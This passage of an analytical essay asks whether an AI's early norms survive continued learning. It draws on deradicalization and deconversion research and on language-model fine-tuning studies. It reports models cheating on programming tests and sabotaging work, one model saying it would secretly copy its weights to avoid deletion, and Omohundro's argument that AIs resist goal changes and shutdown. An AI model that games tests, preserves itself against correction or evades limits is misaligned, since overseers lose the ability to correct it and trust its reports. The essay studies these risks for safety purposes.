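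*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) evaluated the rehabilitation programme for detained Tigers and tested the idea of Kruglanski, one of the researchers, that people turn to violence to feel significant. Detainees whose rehabilitation gave them lasting ways to earn significance were less extreme after a year. After release, former detainees also expressed less extreme views than other people in their communities. The McCain Institute adds that participants felt less insignificant after the programme, and that those who felt this change supported extremism less and were less nostalgic for their time with the Tigers.

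If this explanation is right, the programme addressed the need and did not have to teach people from scratch that killing is wrong. In the invented example, the young man's total would fall back below zero as soon as he could earn respect as a carpenter, and his old norm would then be enough to stop him. But the study can't show whether former fighters recovered a norm from childhood or learned a new one in the programme, or what would happen if someone humiliated them again.

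The study has other weaknesses. It measured extremism by what detainees and former detainees said, and people in custody have good reason to tell researchers that they have changed. The Tigers had also just been totally defeated, so supporting them no longer offered much hope. XCEPT (2022), a research programme on conflict, reviewed efforts to reform extremist prisoners and accepts that there is good evidence for Sri Lanka's success, but it doubts that Sri Lanka's programme would work as well elsewhere because of that defeat. *Sri Lanka’s Post-Conflict Strategy* (Dharmawardhane) describes how the government was rebuilding Tamil areas at the same time, which might have softened people's views without any rehabilitation.

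Some Tamils reject this account entirely. Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka’s Post-war ‘Rehabilitation’ Program*, an article on a Tamil advocacy site, claims that detainees suffered terrible abuse and that the programme reinforced many of the grievances behind the war. The site takes a side in the conflict, but if even part of this is true, fear could plausibly explain some of the moderate answers.

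Researchers would have trouble settling the matter even with better data, because they don't agree on what to measure. Horgan and Braddock (2010), in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists*, found no consensus on what counts as success in reforming a terrorist, or even on what reform means. According to XCEPT, a good study would interview many participants and staff and follow people for more than five years, but none of the studies it reviewed met that standard. Engineers who retrained a machine that had started keeping wallets would have the same difficulty as the Sri Lankan researchers if the machine understood that its release depended on its answers.

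### How the norms were lost

Changes in reward partly explain why people leave a religion and why they join an extremist movement. People drift away from a religion that no longer gives them much, and its norms tend to fade. A militant group offers recruits admiration they can't get elsewhere, and this can outweigh a norm that has not weakened. The difference matters for restoring the norm, because an outweighed norm may recover once the competing reward is gone, but a faded one needs new support.

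Changes in concepts also matter in both cases. A person who stops believing in God loses a concept that many of her norms depended on, but she often keeps the norms that had other support. The militant keeps most of his concepts but changes what one of them covers. This smaller change can do more harm. It can also be harder to notice, since he may sincerely repeat every rule his parents taught him.

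Neither case provides much evidence that new learning accidentally overwrites old norms. Former Catholics can usually still say what the Church teaches, and no one in Pew's survey could have reported that studying an unrelated subject had erased their faith. The human brain may protect old lessons from new ones better than an artificial network does, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often a machine would lose a norm this way.

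### Who ends up in the studies

Studies of people who changed can't show how often early norms fail. Suppose that 1 person in 10,000 becomes a violent extremist, that 80 per cent of extremists suffered a serious humiliation beforehand, and that 20 per cent of everyone has suffered one. These figures are invented. The chance that a humiliated person becomes an extremist is then

0.8 × 0.0001 / 0.2 = 0.0004

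or 4 in 10,000. A researcher who interviewed only extremists would hear about humiliation again and again, and might conclude that it destroys people's norms. She would not meet the other 9,996 humiliated people, whose norms against violence were strong enough or who never had the chance to break them.

Religion is easier to study, because Pew surveys the whole population and can count those who stay as well as those who leave. But it counts religious identities, and someone can keep the identity while abandoning its rules, or keep the rules after dropping the identity. Bielefeld University's *The Bielefeld-Based Cross-Cultural Study on Deconversion* explains that researchers in Streib's long-term project managed to interview only 53 people again after ten years. People who agree to talk about their faith a second time may be those who still care about it, which would make what people keep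 from a religion after leaving look more durable than it is.

Even a reliable rate of human radicalization would be hard to apply to machines, because people radicalize in different circumstances and for different reasons, while identical copies might all find the same excuse persuasive. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a company running a million copies would have about 100 that turned against their early norms. The actual number could instead be close to zero for years, then rise to a million after one excuse spread among them.

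## What happens to the values of language models that go on being trained?

No one can test a brain-like AGI yet, but researchers can train a language model further and compare its answers before and after. The model starts with norms, such as refusing to help with crimes, that it learned from human text and its makers' training. Later training sometimes leaves these norms almost unchanged, but sometimes a few thousand harmless examples are enough to weaken them.

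### Which systems learn in use?

Most AI products that seem to learn from their users don't change the model's weights. They store notes and show them to the model in a later conversation. *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of forum posts by Rohan Subramani, Rauno Arike and others, counts this as an early form of continual learning, though it calls current models very weak continual learners. Its examples include the CLAUDE.md and SKILL.md files, in which a programming assistant keeps lessons for its next session. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field mostly treats continual learning as managing context, the text a model has in front of it.

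A few companies do keep changing a model's weights while people are using it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, has trained its Composer model on data from live use and updated it as often as every five hours. Most companies have avoided this because simple methods often damage abilities the model already has. Changing the weights also makes mistakes harder to undo. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that if a harmful document gets into a system's stored notes, someone can delete it, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

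Some people in the industry expect rapid progress toward models that learn on the job. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thinks the problem may be easier than it looks. His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. For now, the best available substitute is *fine-tuning*, in which researchers train a finished model further on examples they choose.

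### Where a model's opinions come from

After pretraining, a language model usually goes through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to reproduce good answers, and then preference training, where it learns to favour one answer over another. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these stages sets the opinions a model expresses.

They trained four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and tested them repeatedly along the way. The test had 550 questions on 11 topics, such as whether a country should stop immigration. Each model answered every question five times, and GPT-4o, another language model, estimated how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these judgements and agreed with 92 per cent. The *drift magnitude* for a stance is

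M = v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>start</sub>

where v is the average probability of that stance at the start or end of a training stage. If a model's answers go from 20 per cent supportive to 50 per cent, M is 0.3. A second measure, *drift time*, is the share of the training that passes before the stance gets close to its highest or lowest point.

Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' opinions early in training. When the smallest Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak after 9 per cent of the training. When the same model trained instead on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, it became no more neutral, but its support for immigration rose by 0.15. Both datasets were meant to teach models to follow instructions, but 72 per cent of the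 relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 per cent of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The models picked up these stances, as we would expect from imitative learning.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference training with popular datasets then changes little, but their figures are less clear. With one such dataset, support for action on climate change rose by 0.01, 0.20 or 0.27, depending on the training method. Two of those shifts are larger than the 0.15 shift they treat as a real effect of Alpaca, although the topics differ.

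They suspected that opinions moved so little because the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets differ mainly in style. So they had a language model write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it for each of 9,453 prompts. Training that favoured the supportive answers raised the model's support for immigration by 0.53 with a method called DPO and by 0.15 with one called SimPO. A third method, a form of reinforcement learning called PPO, hardly changed the model's stance whichever side it rewarded.

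Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to PPO's penalty for departing from the earlier model. When they weakened the penalty, the model's opinions moved more. So rewarding a new opinion doesn't have to displace the old one if the designers build in something that resists the change. But the study tested persistence only in models' answers to single questions, where it is easiest to check.

### How harmless lessons weaken refusals

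In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model refuses harmful requests, which is closer to conduct. They measured how often attempts to get forbidden help succeeded and how close the model was to losing its refusals. Earlier research had found that a model's refusals can stay reliable until its weights move past a certain point, and then suddenly collapse.

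To estimate how much room a model has before that point, the researchers nudged its weights in 100 random directions and recorded the attack success rate, S, after nudges of different sizes, α. Their score, called VISAGE, is the average safety margin that remains:

VISAGE = average of (100 − S(α))

If attacks succeed 30 per cent of the time on average, the score is 70. This average leaves out any nudge after which every attack succeeds. *Alignment drift* is the score before further training minus the score after it.

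Bach and colleagues then fine-tuned two models on Dolly, a set of about 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers. They used only 3,000 examples each time and chose them by the size of the *gradient*, which measures how strongly an example pushes the weights to change.

| Examples used | Qwen: score kept | Qwen: attacks that succeeded | Llama: score kept | Llama: attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
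| None (original model) | 100% | 2.1% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 62% | 18.4% | 72% | 15.1% |
| Random choice | 73% | 12.7% | 78% | 9.8% |
| Middling gradients | 83% | 5.8% | 88% | 4.9% |

The most damaging examples tended to be tasks with very short answers, such as sorting items into categories, and none contained anything immoral. The models usually wrote at length, so each short answer required a large correction. The tax lesson in the earlier three-weight network did damage in a similar way, by making a large correction to a weight that the wallet rule also used.

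Bach and colleagues favour a more specific explanation, that fine-tuning lets a model revert towards its state after pretraining, before it learned to refuse. After training on the examples with the largest gradients, both models gave answers closer to those of their pretrained versions. But the link between individual examples and movement in that direction was modest, and it appeared in different parts of the two networks.

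In a longer experiment, the models learned general instructions, mathematics, medicine and reading comprehension in turn. With ordinary training, the average attack success rate was 36.7 per cent for a Qwen model and 44.2 per cent for a Llama model. Training only on examples with moderate gradients cut these rates to 10.2 and 18.3 per cent. Elastic weight consolidation, which holds important weights near their old values, cut Qwen's rate to 17.4 per cent but Llama's only to 40.2 per cent. On a second, more varied set of attacks, Llama did slightly worse with this method than with ordinary training. The rates varied widely from one stage of training to the next, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

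### When one bad habit spreads

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote computer code with security holes and didn't tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a set of selected questions that had nothing to do with code. Some answers said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. Betley and colleagues called this *emergent misalignment*.

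They also tried a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant's code was just as insecure, but the model trained on it did not turn hostile. This suggests that the hostile model had learned more than how to write insecure code. In human text, someone who secretly sabotages a stranger's program is likely to do other bad things, so a model that has learned to continue such text may have learned to write as that sort of person.

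Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) later produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, including models with as few as half a billion weights. Wang and colleagues (2025), at OpenAI, found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse it. The original norms may therefore have been suppressed rather than erased, like the extinguished responses that return in animals.

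The experiment most relevant to a reward-driven machine used reinforcement learning. At Anthropic, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then rewarded it for passing the tests. The model learned to cheat. It also began to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage other work, although no one had rewarded it for either. When the training instructions said that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but the wider misconduct did not appear. Rewarding one behavior can therefore damage norms about others, and how far the damage spreads depends on how the learner interprets the rewarded behavior.

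A brain-like AGI might not generalise in the same way, because it would not have learned to write as the characters in human text. But Byrnes's example of an AGI that gets away with small offences suggests that a similar result could come about in another way.

### A new belief about who matters

Changing a model's concepts can also change its behavior. One researcher tested this in 2026 by training Qwen3-32B on 6,903 made-up documents about a scientific consortium that concludes in 2027 that advanced language models are moral persons, with interests that their users have a real obligation to consider. The model came to treat this as true on several tests of belief, including some in which it was told that it had just learned something false.

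The researcher then asked about an AI that had stolen from its user's bitcoin wallet because it thought it deserved payment for degrading work. The original model almost never sided with the AI. After training, 38 per cent of its answers were more sympathetic to the AI than to the human. Learning a supposed fact about who has moral claims had changed how the model judged the case, though nobody had rewarded it for excusing theft. Showing the original model a summary of the invented news had an even larger effect, so training was not necessary.

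Longer tests gave more mixed results. Another AI played a user or an employer in seven situations, usually with five conversations for each. In interviews about AI welfare, the trained model argued for its own moral status, and in one conversation it said it would secretly copy its weights to avoid deletion. The invented report covered only 11 particular models, and the trained model was not one of them. In five workplace situations, including one in which it could approve unauthorised payments to another AI, the trained model behaved much like the original. In the remaining situation, it made up the results of software tools, which obscured any effect of the new belief.

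This was a small project with one model and one invented fact, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. The pattern resembles OpenAI's result with "aligned" and "misaligned" documents, which changed results more on tests close to the training material than on realistic ones. A new belief seems to change a language model's behavior mainly when something in the situation triggers it. The finding would be less reassuring for an agent that kept thinking about its work between tasks and could connect the belief to new situations on its own.

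### Agents that work for months

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, the third post in the 2026 series, argues that an agent that learned on the job would in effect go through a further stage of training, based on its work. People who bill by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent rewarded for billed hours might too. The post's closest example is an agent that Wang and colleagues (2026) trained to help a simulated student with homework while avoiding obvious signs of AI writing. CodeBot's six months among programmers were invented, and in the tests of moral personhood another model played the human. So the evidence that agents' values drift over long periods of use comes from simulations and thought experiments, not from observing agents over months of real work.

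Better simulations would be hard to build. According to the post, evaluators could give an agent many artificial memories, but would struggle to reproduce the effects that build up as each month's decisions shape the next month's work.

The post also describes *value systematization*, a form of drift that can happen without bad incentives. An agent comes to see its separate values as special cases of a simpler one, as utilitarians have done with ordinary moral intuitions. It might decide that returning lost wallets was just a way to reduce harm, and then keep one that belongs to a millionaire who would never miss it. An agent with lasting memory could retain this conclusion and act on it for years. If many copies shared that memory, they could all adopt it.

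Some evidence from real use suggests that a set of attitudes can spread between conversations. The post cites reports of chatbot personas that encouraged users to publish text that would recreate the same persona elsewhere. These personas needed people to spread them, but agents with a shared memory could spread attitudes without people's help.

### Can a model learn by imitation how to keep learning?

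If a language model could go on learning for years by imitation, it might keep the norms it first learned from human text. In March 2026, Byrnes argued that a model cannot go on learning this way, because it cannot pick up continual learning by imitation.

Byrnes's argument starts with a network trained to imitate another system as it learns. The other system, a reinforcement learner, begins with no skill at the video game Breakout and improves over a million rounds of training, which change its weights. The imitator's own weights are then fixed. To imitate the learner properly, it would have to keep improving at new games as the learner would, using only its temporary activity. Byrnes thinks this activity can't replace a million weight changes, so the imitator can learn to play as a good player does but not how to become good at a new game.

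Byrnes gives a second example to show why more context would not help. Suppose a company trained a language model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then gave it a linear algebra textbook to read during a conversation. He predicts that it could not solve hard problems that went beyond the book. A model processes text through a fixed number of layers each time it produces a word. Eigenvectors, a later topic in the book, require an understanding of matrices, which requires still earlier ideas, and he doubts that a model could build all of these from nothing in so few steps. A student would need weeks, but her brain would change as she read, so she might come to understand pages that had made no sense to her at first.

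One critic replied that a model can write notes to itself. Each note goes back in at the first layer, so the model can build on its earlier conclusions over more than one pass through the layers. Training by reward might also teach it to write explanations it can readily use. Byrnes answered that the notes would only add to the textbook, and that the model would still have to understand them from scratch for every new word. The critic still thought notes might work, but was a little less confident. Nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Another critic accepted most of the reasoning but attributed the limit to the standard design of language models rather than imitation, since a network with a richer internal memory might not have it.

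If Byrnes is right, a language model that learned for years would need some other process to change its weights, such as a program that collects its experiences and trains it on them. Its norms would then depend on that training. If the program trained the model to succeed at its job, the norms from human text would have to survive a long period of learning that did nothing to support them. Another commenter noted that people also learn from countless small surprises. A model could similarly gain a lot of knowledge by learning to predict what happens around it, rather than by copying people or pursuing results. This wouldn't require rewarding any particular conduct, but the results with harmless fine-tuning suggest that even this could damage its norms.

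### Would small updates keep the old norms?

Some people expect continual learning to require much less change to a model than Byrnes expects. One participant in the debate long argued that models would need to change their weights, but now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning will be enough. The model would then remain mostly a product of human text and keep its early norms. The PPO result supports this hope, as do the experiments in which reinforcement learning preserved old skills because it changed a model's behaviour so little.

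The penalty in PPO shows what such a policy depends on. The training maximises the reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, so a larger β means a stronger pull towards the reference. If training finds the best possible answer to this trade-off, the odds of keeping a wallet rather than returning it become

new odds = reference odds × e<sup>d/β</sup>

where d is the extra reward for keeping it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference model keeps 1 wallet in 100, that d is 1 and that β is 10. The model will then keep about 1.1 in 100. If the reference is always the original model, the figure stays there however long the training lasts.

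If engineers use the latest version as the reference for each new round, the same small change repeats. Each round multiplies the odds that the model keeps a wallet it finds by about 1.105, and after 46 rounds it keeps more than half of them. With daily updates, that would take less than seven weeks, and no single update would look alarming. The 2026 series makes a related distinction between *bounded* updates, which keep a model within some distance of the version its makers tested, and *unbounded* ones, which can take it any distance from that version over time.

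Keeping the original as the reference is safer but has limits. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty: if d were 50, the model would keep 60 per cent of wallets. The penalty also applies to useful changes as much as to bad ones, so it would hold back new skills too. Byrnes's disagreement with the optimists is partly about this. If useful learning requires only small changes, engineers can use a strong penalty, but a machine meant to develop new sciences may have to change a great deal.

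The experiments don't show how well such penalties work. In Bach and colleagues' study, a penalty for departing from the original model's answers lowered the success rate of attacks only from 36.7 to 33.5 per cent in one model and from 44.2 to 43.6 per cent in another. That study trained models on supplied answers and measured refusals, while the PPO experiment let a model learn from its own answers and measured opinions. Any of these differences, or the strength of the penalty, could explain why the penalty worked in the PPO experiment but had little effect in Bach and colleagues' study.

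### From language models to a reward-driven machine

The finding that carries over most easily to a brain-like AGI is that training on harmless tasks can damage a norm. This damage depends on the norm and the tasks sharing weights, not on how the system first acquired the norm. The damage might be smaller in a machine with something like the brain's protection against forgetting, but its makers could not assume that harmless tasks would leave its values intact.

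The cases in which values lasted are less reassuring. In *Value Drifts*, supervised fine-tuning set the models' opinions by training them to reproduce text. On Byrnes's account, such training would teach a brain-like AGI what people say without making it care. The PPO experiment then counteracted the effect of the reward by penalizing the model for moving away from its earlier version. The value function in the example of the 35 wallets has no such penalty.

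Language models also learn by reward for only a short time compared with the lifetime that Byrnes imagines. A closer test could extend the earlier experiment with the simulated caregiver, in which the agent's prediction of her approval stopped changing when she left. Researchers could let that prediction keep changing while the agent learned new tasks among simulated people with other standards, and see how long the first caregiver's lessons lasted.

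## What could keep early norms in place, and should they always be kept?

Engineers who want a machine to keep returning wallets for decades could test and correct it as it works, or build in a mechanism that preserves the rule. No single measure protects against all three ways of losing a norm. For example, replaying old lessons and protecting important weights guard against accidental overwriting, but neither helps the machine work out how an old rule applies to a new concept.

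### A drive that keeps rewarding the norm

With a built-in social drive such as Approval Reward, the machine could still be rewarded for following norms after its teachers had gone. For example, it would get a small reward for returning a wallet whenever it imagined their approval. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes guesses that compassion and norm-following in the human brain come from the equivalent of dozens to hundreds of lines of code, but nobody knows yet what those lines are.

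The main objection is that such a drive rewards whatever the machine's company approves of. In the earlier example, returning a wallet cost the machine 0.2 and imagined approval was worth 0.5. Suppose that the machine now spends a share w of its time with people who approve of returning wallets, and the rest with people who disapprove just as strongly. Its total reward for returning one is

0.5w − 0.5(1 − w) − 0.2 = w − 0.7

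The norm therefore lasts only if the machine spends more than 70 per cent of its time among people who approve. Engineers might arrange that for one machine, but they could hardly do so for a million copies that work wherever their owners send them.

The machine might also stop caring what people think. One of Byrnes's readers pointed out that we don't ask whether birds approve of our lunch, although birds have preferences and we can observe them. An AGI that mostly interacted with other AGIs might come to disregard human approval in the same way. Byrnes replied that this would depend on design details that nobody has worked out, including settings with no counterpart in an animal brain.

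Or the AI might find an easier source of approval. People have invented ice cream and video games, which satisfy innate drives more directly than anything their ancestors had. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes says that technology has not yet done this very effectively for social drives, but he worries that virtual friends will, and that an AGI with human-like social instincts could fail in the same way. If it could get approval from a simulated admirer, it would have less reason to return a lost wallet to earn the owner's gratitude.

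### People who stay in touch

Continued human contact addresses changes in the machine's concepts as well as in its reward, because people can tell it how an old rule applies to something new. Much of today's work with language models roughly follows this pattern, since a person who discovers something with a model can reconsider what she wants before the next step. Byrnes is happy with this arrangement but expects it to end, because he thinks people will eventually build AIs that can develop new ideas without a human at every step.

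Correction also requires humans to understand the system. A weaker, trusted AI could supervise instead, but this again faces Byrnes's objection that the supervisor would have to learn the system's new concepts and might change as a result. He calls such work "inherently corrupting" and says he would gradually stop trusting a supervisor that did it. He also doesn't know how to make even a weak brain-like AGI trustworthy, so he has no trusted supervisor to start with.

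A supervisor could change in this way, but the argument doesn't establish how often that would happen. Most detectives learn how fraudsters think without committing fraud themselves. Byrnes's distinction between knowing and caring suggests that a supervisor could learn the machine's concepts without changing its values, just as reading about cocaine didn't make him want it. The danger is greater if the machine changed because its new concepts no longer included anything like an owner, since any mind that began to think in those terms would also have difficulty applying the old rule.

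### Freezing what the machine values

Engineers could freeze the value function once the machine had learned its norms and let only the world model keep learning. Returning wallets without praise would then no longer weaken the rule about returning them, and lessons in tax law could not overwrite the machine's values. But the value function would still be scoring thoughts supplied by a changing world model. If the machine met a kind of property that didn't exist during its moral training, the frozen function would give it an accidental score that no later experience could correct.

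Old concepts could also change in ways that weaken an early norm. Suppose a simple machine has a frozen value function that gives a score of −10 to keeping anything that switches on one signal in its world model. During moral training, that signal meant "someone owns this". The machine then learns about insurance and reorganises its concepts, so that the signal now means "someone will be out of pocket". A wallet whose owner is fully insured no longer switches the signal on, so the machine would keep the wallet even though its value function had not changed.

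Freezing would also make the machine worse at its job, because it could not learn from experience which new plans were promising. A narrower proposal is to make a few learned concepts, such as honesty, permanent goals and let the other values keep changing. Byrnes thinks this might improve on what Ev did, but the chosen concepts would have to survive repeated ontological crises without later correction. He goes no further than calling such plans "not completely certain to cause human extinction".

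### Testing during use

Repeated testing could reveal the loss of a norm by any of the three routes while engineers still had time to respond, though it doesn't protect the norm itself. But each result describes the machine only as it was before its next update. In the earlier example of a language model with daily updates, each update multiplied the odds that the model would keep a wallet by about 1.105. If engineers tested it every thirty updates, the odds would grow about twentyfold between tests. A model that kept 1 wallet in 100 at one test would keep about 17 in 100 by the next.

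More frequent tests would have to be short, and short tests miss rare failures. If a machine keeps 1 wallet in 100, its chance of returning all 300 wallets in a test is

0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 0.05

So 300 wallets would usually be enough to catch it. Engineers would need about 30,000 wallets to be equally sure of catching a machine that kept 1 in 10,000, and they would have to repeat the test after the next update. They would also have to make sure the machine could not tell a test from a real find.

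Byrnes favours testing before release but doesn't think it can give high confidence. He says he is "radically uncertain" about what humanity will be like in the future, even though he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can observe his own mind. A company that wants an AI to run a business needs one that can work out things nobody foresaw, and testers can't test for those things in advance.

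### Would the machine guard its own norms?

The machine might also protect its own norms. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argues that almost all self-improving AIs will protect their utility functions from modification. He calls this a drive, meaning a tendency that will be present unless designers counteract it.

Omohundro reasons that an agent judges a change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a robot cares only about chess and plays 100 games a day. Someone offers to make it care about checkers too, so that it would split its time equally between the two games. By its present standard, the robot would lose 50 games of chess a day and gain nothing from the checkers, so it refuses. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on the same paper, he imagines an arsonist persuading a book-loving agent to burn books, which would make the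 agent work against what it used to care about.

Omohundro allows three exceptions, two of which he considers unlikely to matter. In the third, an agent gives itself a real desire for revenge and reveals it to deter others from harming it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) also describes bargains. A very poor system might accept payment to start promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Similarly, a machine might give up its wallet rule in exchange for something it wanted more.

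The closest human parallel is deliberately leaving some options unexplored, as described earlier. Someone might refuse heroin because she doesn't want to become a person who would neglect her children for it. A machine that cared about honesty could likewise turn down a job at the depot where the staff keep what they find.

But Omohundro's argument fits a brain-like AGI less well than the chess robot. He has in mind a system that writes down its goals and deliberates before changing them. A brain-like AGI's values would change a little with each experience, whether or not it decided to change them. It could protect them only by predicting which experiences would change them. People know what heroin does, but they can't tell which of their next thousand conversations will make them slightly less honest.

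The argument also applies better to goals about the future, such as curing cancer next year, than to rules of conduct. A machine that dislikes keeping wallets may not care what it will dislike next year. Byrnes distinguishes preferences about how the world turns out from other preferences, such as wanting to be a good friend. He thinks the worry that an AI's preferences about outcomes would eliminate the others as it reflected on itself is probably wrong or overstated, though he isn't certain. If the worry is justified, a machine might protect its plan to build up a company but lose its honesty.

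At best, a machine would protect only the norms it already endorsed. If it returned wallets only for the thanks, it would have no reason to preserve the habit itself. It would also protect mistaken norms that it endorsed. If the machine that handed wallets to whoever was standing nearest had come to value doing so, it would have the same reason to resist an engineer's correction as the book lover has to resist the arsonist. Omohundro expects such systems to resist being switched off and to treat any barrier as a problem to solve. Goal protection would therefore help only if the engineers had taught the right norms before the machine could defend them.

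### The young Russian

People sometimes try to protect their ideals from their own future selves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a young socialist in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and that the man asking for her consent is only "his corrupted later self".

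In middle age he does ask. Normally the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit compares the case with that of a man who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore his later begging because addiction clouds his judgement. But the middle-aged Russian may be thinking clearly. If his wife still feels bound, she does so because she believes she made her promise to the young man she married, who is no longer there to release her. Parfit finds this way of thinking natural. In his view, a person's survival consists largely in psychological connections such as memories, intentions and character, which can weaken over a lifetime.

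An AGI and its makers could copy the arrangement. While the AGI was still honest, it could ask its makers to ignore any later request to relax the wallet rule, which would put them in the wife's position.

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the arrangement doesn't work on Parfit's own terms. Parfit accepts that people can bind only themselves by a promise. If the middle-aged man is a different self, the young man had no right to sign away the older man's land. His wife has lived through the same twenty years or so, and if they have changed her as much as him, she is no longer the self who promised. If neither has changed completely, she keeps some of her obligation while he keeps some of his right to release her, and Beck says it is unclear whether these cancel out.

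Beck's point about the wife resembles Byrnes's point about the supervising AI, since both guardians keep learning. The makers of an AGI would have the same problem. After thirty years, they or their successors might have new views about property and grant the machine's request because they now agreed with it.

### Growth or drift?

The young socialist's ideals make it easy to take his side. Now suppose a young heir in a Russia that still has serfs has a family that taught him to beat them and to think of mercy as weakness. Afraid that he will go soft, he makes his wife promise never to let him free them. By forty he has come to know some of them well, is ashamed of how he treated them, and asks her to let him free them. The arrangement is the same as before, but few people would want her to refuse, so a norm can't be worth keeping just because it came first.

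Asking the men themselves doesn't help, because both young men would reject their later views and both older men accept them. It may be more useful to ask how each change came about. Parfit's examples suggest that we should discount changes of mind that result from addiction, extreme stress or extraordinary temptation. We could also ask who benefits. The socialist would keep vast estates by changing his mind, while the other heir would lose his serfs. Research on moral disengagement suggests that people are good at finding reasons to do what already attracts them, so we should be more suspicious of a change that benefits the person making it.

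Engineers could apply the same rule of thumb to a machine. If it revised its idea of ownership and ended up keeping more wallets, they should examine its reasoning more closely than if it ended up keeping fewer. But the rule would sometimes mislead them. A woman whose parents taught her to obey her husband in everything benefits from abandoning that norm, and she is right to abandon it.

The engineers' own norms may also be mistaken in ways they can't yet see. One of Byrnes's readers said that we probably wouldn't want a present-day AGI to share the colonial values of the 1600s, and people three centuries from now may say something similar about ours. Byrnes's current example is that governments allow and often fund research on dangerous viruses, although he thinks the risk of a catastrophic leak far outweighs any benefit. An AI that could only defer to people's present preferences wouldn't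 help persuade them to stop.

### Trusting the drives or fixing limits

Since we can't predict where an AGI's learning will lead, Byrnes suggests we might endorse the process without knowing the outcome. Programmers would give the machine social and moral drives they were happy with, probably resembling human ones in some respects. They would then accept whatever it came to want after learning and reflection as good. He calls this the "cop-out option", but points out that we already do it with our children. Every generation has new ideas and ends up somewhere its parents did not expect, and we generally feel good about leaving the future to the next generation.

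One critic replied that he is happy to do so only if the next generation can't do anything irreversible, such as locking in its own values or ruining the biosphere. Until now, later generations have been able to correct their predecessors' mistakes, but AI could quickly bring technology that makes some mistakes permanent. The comparison with children is also imperfect because they are born with much the same drives as their parents, whereas an AGI's drives would be new.

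Byrnes answered that if human reasoning and social instincts can lead somewhere good, they can do so in an AI that has both. The odds might even be better, since programmers could in principle weaken its desire for status. He admitted that they might also be worse, because humans are at least familiar, and programmers may not understand what they have made until it is too late. He defended the idea as possibly the least bad plan available.

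The alternative is to set limits that learning cannot change. These limits need not be values. For example, engineers could require a person's signature before a machine copied itself, edited its reward function or moved more than a certain sum of money. This requirement would work the same way even if the machine's honesty or its concept of ownership had changed. Omohundro objects that an intelligent system will look for ways around any limit that conflicts with its goals. Even if designers gave it a revulsion at changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the work. Designers who set fixed limits would therefore still need to give the machine good drives.

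Strict limits could still be useful alongside such drives, especially for preventing the irreversible mistakes the critic raised. If a machine changes its mind about umbrellas, someone can correct it next week, so strict limits there would prevent growth for little benefit.

### No better than a decent person

Perhaps we should not expect a machine to keep its norms perfectly. In *Position Paper*, Minai (2025) proposes a standard called *bounded alignment*, in which an agent's behaviour need not be the best possible but must be "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone who deals with the agent or is affected by it. Minai would ask no more of an AGI than we ask of well-behaved people and trained animals.

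He argues that no AGI worth having could meet a stricter standard. Even a robot waiter or nursing-home attendant would need to act without constant instructions, invent solutions and keep learning. The same abilities would allow it to deceive and disobey, and it could lose its "factory settings" for good behaviour through gradual dilution or by its own choice.

Minai would make good conduct last by teaching values from the start, in stages that match the agent's growing abilities. Today's developers usually train a powerful model first and then try to civilise it, which he compares to civilising an adult raised by wolves. A child learns not to have tantrums, and a puppy is house-trained, before facing more complicated choices. Minai hopes that violating values embedded this deeply would become "mentally intolerable" for the agent. He also suggests permanent built-in features that would limit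 or expose bad behaviour before it became dangerous. But he accepts that even deep values may fail under stress or bad influences, as they do in people.

Bounded alignment would leave a machine some room to improve on what it was taught, and it matches how we judge one another. Most people would still call a neighbour honest if she had kept one lost banknote in her life. But rare lapses add up when a machine has many copies. Suppose a machine keeps one of every 10,000 lost items it finds and returns the rest. At that rate, a person who found one item a week would keep one about every 192 years. A million copies of the machine, each handling a hundred items a day, would keep 10,000 items daily.

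Machines may also be harder to control than human neighbours. Courts and other people can restrain a dishonest person, but Minai warns that if AGIs became significantly more intelligent than us, we might be no more able to constrain their attitudes than chimpanzees are to constrain ours.

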